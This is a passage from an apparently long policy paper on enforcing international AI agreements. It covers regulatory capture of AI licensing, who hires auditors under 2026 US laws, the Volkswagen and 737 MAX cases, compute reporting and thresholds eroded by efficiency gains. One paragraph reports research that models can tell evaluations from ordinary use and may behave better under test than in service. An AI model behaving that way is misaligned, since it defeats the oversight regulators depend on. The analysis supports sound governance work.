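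Many claims of regulatory capture lack sufficient evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and he expected it to favour the railways more as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

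Proponents of requiring proof of intent accept that this standard will miss some real cases of capture. Other members of an AI regime could rarely meet it, since the best evidence of intent would be in a company's emails. They would usually not need to, since a member can stop meeting its obligations whatever its motive. Intent matters more when the other members choose a remedy. For example, training helps officials who don't understand the test results, but not those who understand them and approve the model anyway.

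Capture can make regulation stricter or looser. A leading developer might want licence conditions so expensive that no newcomer could meet them, the kind of capture that worried economists in the mid-twentieth century. Or it might want tests so easy that every model passes, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Only the easy tests would normally breach a safety agreement. A member that shut out newcomers with excessive conditions could meet all its international duties while harming its consumers.

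### Other explanations for the same record

Suppose a licensing office used to reject one application in ten, and developers submit 20 models a year. If nothing has changed and each application is independent, the chance of a year without a rejection is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and the chance of two such years in a row is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. One year without a rejection is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, but two in a row are a good reason to investigate. Even then, the cause could be better models, since developers learn what the office rejects.

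A licensing office whose errors favour industry may be incompetent rather than captured. Incompetent officials should also refuse some harmless models, but firms appeal against the errors that hurt them and keep quiet about the others, so the errors left uncorrected will come to favour industry. A better test is whether the officials noticed the problem. An incompetent office misses it, while a captured office's file may contain an engineer's warning and a manager's decision to set it aside.

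Officials may also agree with a company because the company is right. Reiss (2014) argues that close relations can give an agency better information, improve compliance and prevent unintended consequences. A company's support for a rule also does not prove that it captured the rule-maker. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed the framework that California, New York and Illinois share for frontier AI, but it may prefer one set of rules to fifty. To test for honest agreement, auditors could remove the applicant's name from a file and ask another member's regulator to decide it. They could also look for decisions that denied the firm something it badly wanted.

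Bribery can be a means of capture, and investigators can look for the payment. But capture can also happen without a crime. An official may hope for a job with the applicant or fear its lawyers. After years of working with the same engineers, he may come to see questions as they do, a process that the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

An article on ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that courts are poorly placed to distinguish between these explanations. It supports a proposal by the US senator Sheldon Whitehouse to have inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, assess whether industry has captured those agencies. In an AI regime, auditors from the international body could do something similar if the agreement let them read internal files.

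### How it could happen to an AI licence

The process could start when a new regulator has no tests of its own for, say, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and so reasonably asks the developer to propose some. The developer then writes the tests, chooses the pass mark, runs the tests and reports the results. Even without cheating, it can miss a dangerous ability, because results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to draw that ability out, and a team with a release date has little reason to spend another month trying. If the regulator only reads the report, it can't see what a more determined tester would have found.

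Outside assessors would help, but the applicant usually chooses and pays them. An assessor that fails too many models will lose clients to one that fails fewer, and its staff may hope to work for the companies they assess. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment on this arrangement with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much the change in payment alone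 contributed.

Deadlines can also make licensing serve the firms. Many licensing laws treat an application as approved if the regulator has not objected within a fixed period, because firms reasonably complain about officials who never answer. But when an office is short of evaluators, most applications are approved by default. A developer can make this more likely by filing several applications at once, or by delivering thousands of pages in the last week before the deadline. A rule that pauses the deadline until the application is complete removes some of this advantage, though the firm and the regulator will then argue about what counts as complete.

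Waivers accumulate in a similar way. A regulator might excuse one developer from a test because a foreign rival has just released a comparable model. The next applicant asks for the same treatment, and refusing would look unfair. After a few years, most licences could rest on exceptions that nobody has reviewed. Refusals can also disappear if officials warn firms in private and the firms withdraw weak applications before a decision. That may be good regulation, so auditors should count withdrawals, conditions and requests for more evidence as well as refusals.

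### What interviews found about AI companies

The best-known empirical study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), predates any licensing scheme. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy in the United States which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mainly worried that regulation would be absent, weak, or focused on some goals at the expense of others. These outcomes are mostly forms of corrosive capture.

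Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, and academic capture, where companies shape research through funding or access, came up in 10. Information management, or control over what officials learn, came up in nine. The use of status to win officials over and influence through the media came up in seven each.

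These figures count how many experts raised each channel, not how often a channel changed a decision, and the interviews could not establish what would have happened without the companies. They still suggest looking at the period before anyone applies for a licence, because much of the influence the experts described happens then. A regulator that learned about the technology from the companies might approve every application without being pressured.

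Later work is mostly argument. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use AI safety work to steer governments away from binding oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that lawyers, schools, doctors and media firms threatened by AI could also try to sway a regulator. The warning about these other groups is fair, but private supervisors could be captured too, especially if the companies choose them. Some newer research examines written evidence, including *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which studies how evidence reaches regulators through public comments. A signed, dated comment is easier to check than an expert's recollection.

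### Who hires the auditors in 2026

Three American arrangements made in 2026 rely on outside auditors. A licensing regime could easily adopt the same methods of choosing and paying assessors, although none of the three is a licence of the kind Trager and colleagues propose.

| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if they are large | No | They have promised one, without legal force |
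| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The firm that wants the audit | The company |
| Who pays? | The developer | The audited firm, at market rates | Unspecified, presumably the company |
| Who sets the standard? | The developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks | A state agency, after consulting industry and others | The companies, at regular meetings |

Illinois has the only compulsory scheme of the three. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate covers developers with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under that version, the auditor must see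 all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and it redacts the report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper (2026) found that the signed law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. An official who suspected an auditor of being too lenient would therefore have to judge from the developer's redacted version.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) bars these organizations from accepting fees that depend on their findings, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. The agency must set up working groups on standards, with members including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version would have had a state commission write the standards for auditors,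 according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

A companion law also changed in the legislature. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans this only while the auditor is working on the audit, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could therefore join a company right after giving it a favourable report, although the law also forbids audits where a relationship could reasonably impair the auditor's independence. The change probably suits the industry, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without evidence of who asked for it and why. Legislators might have feared that a long ban would leave the state short of auditors.

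The White House accord of 29 September is the loosest. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to report the findings to a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither sets a single testing method nor provides for a government-appointed auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not saying who may do the assessments or what independence means. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave both questions open.

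Illinois and California have banned the crudest arrangement, in which an auditor's fee depends on its verdict. They still allow a subtler one, since a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year. None of the three arrangements includes the reforms the Gujarat researchers introduced, where an outsider assigned the auditor and a common fund paid the bill.

### Volkswagen and European car approval

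A carmaker that wanted to sell a model in the European Union needed approval from only one national authority, which the carmaker chose. Every other member state had to accept the approval, and only the authority that had granted it could withdraw it. The carmaker also chose and paid one of the testing companies the authority had designated, which did much of the work. For the emissions test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds that engineers knew in advance.

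EU law had banned defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test, since 2007. In 2011 scientists at the Commission's own research centre published road measurements showing that diesel cars built to the Euro 5 standard emitted on average 0.62 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, more than three times the limit of 0.18. Excess emissions alone did not prove cheating, because the law then applied only the laboratory test. But a European Parliament inquiry later found that no national authority had looked for defeat devices before the scandal broke in September 2015.

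Outsiders found Volkswagen's excess emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States, where the limits were stricter than in Europe, partly hoping to show that diesels could be clean. The team put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but in the road results, published in 2014, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit.

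California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then spent more than a year questioning the company. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but retests found emissions were still high. In September 2015 it admitted that software in the cars detected tests from clues such as speed and steering-wheel position, and turned the emission controls fully on only during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, roughly 8.5 million of them in the EU.

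Volkswagen deceived its regulators, which is different from capturing them. The authorities' lack of curiosity and the vote that followed are better evidence of capture. In October 2015, a few weeks after Volkswagen admitted the deception, national representatives voted on the new road test. The Commission had proposed letting new models emit 1.6 times the laboratory limit at first. After carmakers lobbied, the governments settled on 2.1 times, or 168 milligrams per kilometre against a limit of 80. Some allowance was justified, because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. But the industry had openly asked for a weaker rule and governments with large car industries had supported it, which comes much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than the software does.

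The EU reformed the system with a regulation that was adopted in 2018 and took effect in September 2020. National authorities must now check cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 a vehicle. Other countries can also restrict a non-compliant car without waiting for the authority that approved it. Manufacturers still choose which authority to apply to, so the reform mainly makes it riskier for an authority to be lenient.

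### Boeing's 737 MAX

In the United States, some of the people who certify an aircraft for the FAA work for its manufacturer. By the time of the MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling jet, about 1,500 Boeing employees could approve work on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

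MCAS, the software at the centre of the disaster, could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so it would also work at low speeds. It could act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots had taken more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not realise how powerful MCAS had become when they agreed to leave it out of the manual.

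A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly set off MCAS.

Foreign regulators had usually relied on the FAA's certification and reviewed only selected parts of an American design themselves. After the second crash, they grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March, the day the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. The European Union followed on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. The European regulator then insisted on its own review and conducted test flights. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

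Evidence of capture is stronger here than in the Volkswagen case. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over protecting the rudder cables from engine debris. It also published a 2016 survey in which 39 per cent of responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had perceived undue pressure. Manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and a law signed three weeks before the Lion Air crash pushed the FAA to delegate more. But part of the failure was deception, as Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Regulators who trust a company too much are easier to deceive, so capture and deception are hard to separate even with access to the files.

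Congress tightened the system in December 2020 but did not end delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work.

### Is the expertise only in the firm?

Defenders of delegation usually argue that only the firms can do the work. Boeing's engineers knew the MAX better than any official could, and AI regulators already struggle to hire the specialists they need. Refusing to use the industry's knowledge would also make regulation worse, as Reiss's argument implies. A regulator that repeated every test itself would approve models late and probably miss things the developer already knew.

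The Volkswagen case weakens this defence. Only the company knew how its software worked, but a small university team exposed the cars' excess emissions by measuring them with portable instruments on long drives. Checking an outcome can take far less expertise than producing it. The European authorities could have commissioned the same tests, and the European Commission's own scientists had already shown that the instruments worked.

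The MAX gives the defence more support, because the FAA did need Boeing's engineers. But although somebody at Boeing knew about the slow reaction in the simulator and the larger tail movements, that knowledge did not reach the FAA officials who approved the manual. This is a reason to let a developer run tests and explain its system, but to have the regulator judge how serious a fault would be, with access to the raw results. The European review also showed that a second authority could assemble enough expertise once it decided to, although the MAX was out of service for more than a year and a half in the meantime.

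AI falls between the two. Outsiders can test a model without knowing how the developer trained it, much as the university team tested the cars. But no instrument measures danger the way a sensor measures nitrogen oxides, and a tester who fails to draw out a harmful ability has not shown that the model lacks it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model could therefore behave better in tests than in service, like a car with a defeat device, even if no engineer planned it.

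Both cases favour a right to retest in a regime whose members accept one another's licences. Any member could examine a model that another had licensed, with the same access as the first regulator, and suspend recognition of the licence if the results were bad. Developers would object to giving several governments access to their most valuable product, and states that host laboratories would also worry about secrets leaking. A joint team working on the developer's premises would reduce that risk, as long as the developer did not choose its members or edit its report.

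## Compute reporting that covers less and less

A regulator can license and retest only the models it knows about, and in a regime based on compute it learns about most of them from reports. Chip owners declare what hardware they hold, and developers declare how much compute their training runs use. If these declarations cover a shrinking share of the country's chips, or of its most capable models, the regulator can keep doing careful work on whatever is still reported.

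### What a report would contain

No state has yet filed a compute report under an international agreement, but the proposals have much in common. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include a registry of where chips are, six include tracking of new chips from the factory, and five would have owners report how they use their compute.

A data centre would report the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers, address and owner, and their total in H100-equivalents. It would also list every chip bought, sold, moved or scrapped since its last report. A developer would report each training run above the threshold, with its dates, the chips it used and its total FLOP.

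The national regulator would collect these reports, check them and pass some version of them to the international body. Members would probably argue about how much to pass on, because a list of addresses would help foreign intelligence services as well as inspectors. They would also have to agree on compute thresholds. Four of the eight proposals set a level above which training is forbidden, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

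### Making the totals agree

Firms have an interest in what they report, so a regulator needs records from somebody else. The best are records of chip sales. A data centre's chips at the start of the year, plus purchases, minus sales and scrapped units, should equal its chips at the end, and its purchases should match the manufacturer's sales. Very few companies make the parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

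Even as an outsider, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large facilities, gives the location of just 15 per cent of the chips. Finding out who bought a chip is much easier than finding out where it is now, and resale or smuggling can make a chip untraceable.

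Electricity use provides a second check on reported compute. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. If a data centre reports 8,000 such chips and its bills show a steady 10 megawatts, somebody should ask what is using the other 2 megawatts. But the bills can't show what the chips were doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that it would be hard to tell training from other work by power use if a state were trying to deceive inspectors.

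In "compute accounting", a data centre's operator logs what its chips do and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Over a 90-day quarter, 10,000 H100s provide 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed, one chip-hour yields about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, a third of the quarter's capacity. An operator that can document all but 5 per cent of its chip-hours has therefore shown that it did not carry out such a run. Lower thresholds require more exact accounts, because the missing 5 per cent could still supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to break a limit of 10²⁴.

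Inspectors would also need to check whether the log is accurate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the declared total with an estimate from power meters. They warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have solved several open problems. For now, a regime would have to rely mainly on sales records, bills, inspections and employees willing to talk.

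### Narrowing the rule

A member can shrink its reporting by changing what firms have to report. The simplest way is to raise the compute threshold, and officials may have a respectable reason to do so. The compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold catches more models every year, including some that no longer seem remarkable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and that no known model exceeded 10²⁶. If a government had raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP at that time, firms would have had no known models left to report.

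A government can also exempt its own projects. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that states may hold many chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. Using an exemption written into the agreement is not a breach, but a member could stretch it, for instance by classifying a commercial cluster as military because the defence ministry rents part of it. Members could partly address this by reporting their total number of exempt chips without saying where they are, so that the others would at least see the exemption grow.

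The least visible way for a member to reduce what its compute reporting covers is to change what counts as training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model while keeping the official count low.

| Technique | Effect on the count | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training of a finished model | The developer stops just below the threshold and adds the rest later | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
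| Reuse: a new model learns from an older one | About a tenth of the compute can be enough | Cover the new model if the older one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion: adding untrained parts to a trained model | Saves 20 to 76% | Lower the threshold by the amount saved |
| More compute per answer when the model is in use | Replaces part of the training | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

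The figure of 15 per cent comes from research on how models improve with scale. About 14.4 per cent more training compute lowers a model's error on test data by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest gain researchers can distinguish from noise. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so the rule would exempt nearly everyone who adapts an existing model.

The corrections make the rule more complete but harder to apply. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends compute as a trigger for regulation partly because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. A plain total has both advantages, but each correction adds an estimate that a developer can dispute. Pistillo and Villalobos say that estimates of the savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. They also concede that regulators would struggle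 to monitor extra compute per answer, since hundreds of models are already above 10²³ FLOP.

These gaps exist from the day a law passes, so leaving them open is not backsliding. A member backslides if it used to count fine-tuning and then issues a guidance note excluding it. The threshold in the statute would stay the same, and other members would have to read the regulator's technical notes to notice the change. The accession baseline should therefore include the counting method as well as the threshold.

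### The American reporting duty, 2023–2025

The United States had a reporting rule for just under 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could reach 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, had to report each cluster's size and location.

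In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump took office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025. At the start of that month, no known model had crossed the main reporting threshold of 10²⁶. A year later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the largest training runs probably had, so the duty ended shortly before that threshold would have begun to matter.

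The United States ended this reporting duty entirely and in public. This broke no treaty, because the country had not promised any other state that it would collect the reports. The case mainly shows how easily such a duty can disappear when it rests on one president's order. A member of an AI regime could give the same duty a firmer basis by putting it in a statute, as some American states have since done for their own rules on frontier developers.

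### Reports that arrive late, incomplete or unchecked

A government can keep its reporting rule unchanged and let the reports get worse. Lateness matters more than in most fields, because 10,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a month. A report six months late describes a model that may already have millions of users. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing its threshold or learning that they will.

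Incomplete reports are harder to notice than missing ones. A firm might send an estimate where it used to send a count, or leave out chips it rents from somebody else. If data centres with more than 1,000 chips need a licence, an owner with 1,600 could avoid needing one by putting 800 into each of two subsidiaries. The regulator might also stop comparing reports with sales records, perhaps because the person who did it left. The reports would not change, but firms would gradually learn that nobody checks them.

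When the industry is growing, a rising total of reported chips can hide a fall in coverage. Suppose that when a state joins the regime, buyers there hold 500,000 AI chips according to the manufacturers' records, and firms report 475,000 of them, or 95 per cent. Five years later the buyers hold 2 million and firms report 1.4 million. The reported total has almost tripled, and the government can truthfully announce a record, but coverage has fallen to 70 per cent and the number of unreported chips has grown from 25,000 to 600,000. The international body should track the percentage, and it would need to get the manufacturers' figures directly, because a member that calculates its own coverage controls both the number of chips reported and the total used for comparison.

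### The Greek deficit figures

The best-documented case of a state sending its partners false totals is Greece's reporting of its budget deficit. Members of the euro area must report their deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the reference limit is 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Greece drastically corrected its figures twice.

| Year of the deficit | First figure (% of GDP) | Later figure |
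|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 (November 2004) |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 (September 2004) |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 7.7 (October 2009), 9.4 (November 2010) |
| 2009 | 3.7 (plan reported in spring 2009) | 12.5 (October 2009), 15.4 (November 2010) |

The 1999 figure mattered most for membership, because the other states used it to judge whether Greece could adopt the euro. The 2009 figures were at first only forecasts, and some of the change in them reflected a deep recession and an election year. But 2008 had already ended when Greece first reported that year's deficit as 5.0 per cent, and later revisions nearly doubled it.

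Eurostat had suspected problems for years and repeatedly attached reservations to the Greek figures. It could ask questions, visit Athens to discuss methods and correct numbers it knew to be wrong. But it had no right to inspect the underlying accounts of a ministry or a public hospital, and hospitals' unpaid bills were among the items missing from the deficit. After the first scandal, the European Commission had asked for stronger powers for Eurostat, but member governments refused to give it an auditor's powers. The regulation they adopted in 2005 limited its visits to purely statistical matters.

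Both corrections came soon after an election had put the other main party in power. The new governments had a strong incentive to expose their predecessors' false reports, and no external check had revealed the true numbers before then. In January 2010 the Commission concluded that Greece's statistical office lacked independence from the finance ministry and that its figures were open to political pressure. The timing of the corrections suggests that the months after a change of government are a good time for an AI regime to ask a member to restate its compute totals, and that a regime whose members rarely change governments will lack one of the main ways false reports have come to light.

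The EU then adopted most of what it had rejected. From July 2010, Eurostat could inspect the accounts of public bodies at every level of government when it found significant risks in a country's data. From late 2011, the EU could fine a euro-area state up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt, either deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported health spending, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. In both cases the EU fined the national government for a regional government's misreporting, which is a precedent for holding a member responsible when a province or a state-owned company misreports its chips. The Spanish fine was less than a hundredth of the maximum, so it was probably more a public embarrassment than a financial deterrent.

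Greece created a more independent statistical authority in 2010. Its first head, Andreas Georgiou, produced the 15.4 per cent deficit figure, which Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years over claims that he had inflated the deficit, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair. An official who corrects a member's compute report could face the same anger at home, especially if the correction causes domestic firms to lose their certificate.

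Greece may not have backslid by the definition used here, since the revised figures for its entry year suggest that it misreported from the start. The case still shows the value of an independent total to check reports against. A government's debt should rise each year by roughly the size of its deficit, and Greek debt had often risen by more than the reported deficits explained. Such a gap can have innocent causes, so it did not prove misreporting, but outsiders could see from it where to look. Chip sales could provide a similar check on reported compute, provided that inspectors have the right, which Eurostat lacked, to examine the underlying records when the totals disagree.

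### A threshold that covers less each year

A member can also collect every report on time, check them all and still learn less each year, because the compute needed for a given capability can fall. If it falls by a factor *g* every year, a capability that takes *C* today takes *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. When *g* is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. When *g* is 6, it takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

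| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. The most cited estimate, reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It puts the halving time of the compute needed for a given performance at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, but it cites a 2024 study that is probably the source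 of the first estimate, so the agreement adds little evidence.

Newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is the quantity that matters for a threshold. It finds that this compute fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. It forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. MIRI wants strict limits on training, and fast progress strengthens its case, but Anson Ho, a co-author of the older estimate, has also given a higher figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

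Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. This would help a regime, because runs far below the threshold would gain less than the headline rate suggests. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, has the opposite effect because it increases what small runs gain.

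GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a capability scale from 38 benchmarks. GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65 on that scale, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. A reporting threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

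Thresholds may speed up this decline in coverage a little. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that companies normally want to grow, so they have little reason to shrink to avoid a rule based on size. But compute is a cost they already want to cut, and a threshold gives them one more reason. The effect is probably small for the largest developers, who compete on capability, and larger for a firm whose next model would be just above the threshold.

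### Who is responsible for an outdated threshold

If the agreement fixes the reporting threshold, a member that enforces it meets its obligations, and the regime is at fault for having no way to change the threshold. But if an international body revises the threshold, a member that fails to follow is backsliding by omission. The delay is easy to measure. If the body lowers the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP and gives members six months to adopt it, a member that takes two years lets training runs between those figures go unreported for 18 months longer than allowed. The EU avoids this problem by letting the Commission amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so no member state has to act.

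Efficiency gains are uncertain enough that, under Ho's interval, one year of progress could justify lowering a threshold of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ or to 2 × 10²³. A member that dislikes the stricter number can cite respectable research for the looser one, and nobody could prove bad faith. If revision requires unanimity, that member can block it without breaching any obligation.

An agreement could instead lower the threshold automatically each year unless members vote to stop, so that members who don't want it lowered no longer benefit from delay. The agreement would still have to set a rate, which could be too slow. If the threshold fell threefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold, then after three years the threshold would be 27 times lower and the compute needed 1,000 times lower. The threshold would then be about 37 times too high, compared with 1,000 times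 if it had stayed fixed.

Another solution is to define the threshold by capability. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Legislators dropped this wording from the final version. It would have kept pace with gains in efficiency, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and a regulator willing to accept underestimates could have exempted almost any model.

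A sensible compromise might be to keep the compute threshold and use capability to test it. When it joined, each member could record the weakest model that developers had to report under its threshold. Each year, its regulator would count the new models on its market that perform at least as well as that one, and publish the share that had been reported. If the share fell from 90 per cent to 40, members would still have to decide whether to lower the threshold, but they could not claim that it covered as much as before.

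Lowering the threshold also makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Not all of these do AI work, but a member that applied a lower threshold would have to collect and check reports from many more places, perhaps without a bigger budget. Barnett expects that if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulation through compute would probably stop being feasible. Long before that, a conscientious member could be adding inspectors every year and still be unable to keep up.

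## Large training runs hidden from the regime

A covert training run is a run above the compute threshold that someone deliberately hides from the regime. The term does not cover a developer that miscounts its FLOP or takes advantage of a narrowed reporting rule. Inspectors can ask about a late report or a total that does not add up, but a covert run may leave them with nothing to ask about.

Even if a member met all its other obligations, one covert training run could do more harm than years of lax licensing, because it might produce the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent. The evidence on covert runs consists of estimates, searches for ordinary data centres and smuggled chips, and cases of concealment under older regimes.

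### Whose run it is

The state may be running the project itself, for example through a defence ministry. It can then close the site to visitors, classify the electricity records and forbid the staff to talk. The national regulator may know nothing about the project, in which case questioning even honest officials will not help. Other members have to rely on what they can learn from outside the country. If they do find the site, they can easily attribute it to the state, because the state owns it.

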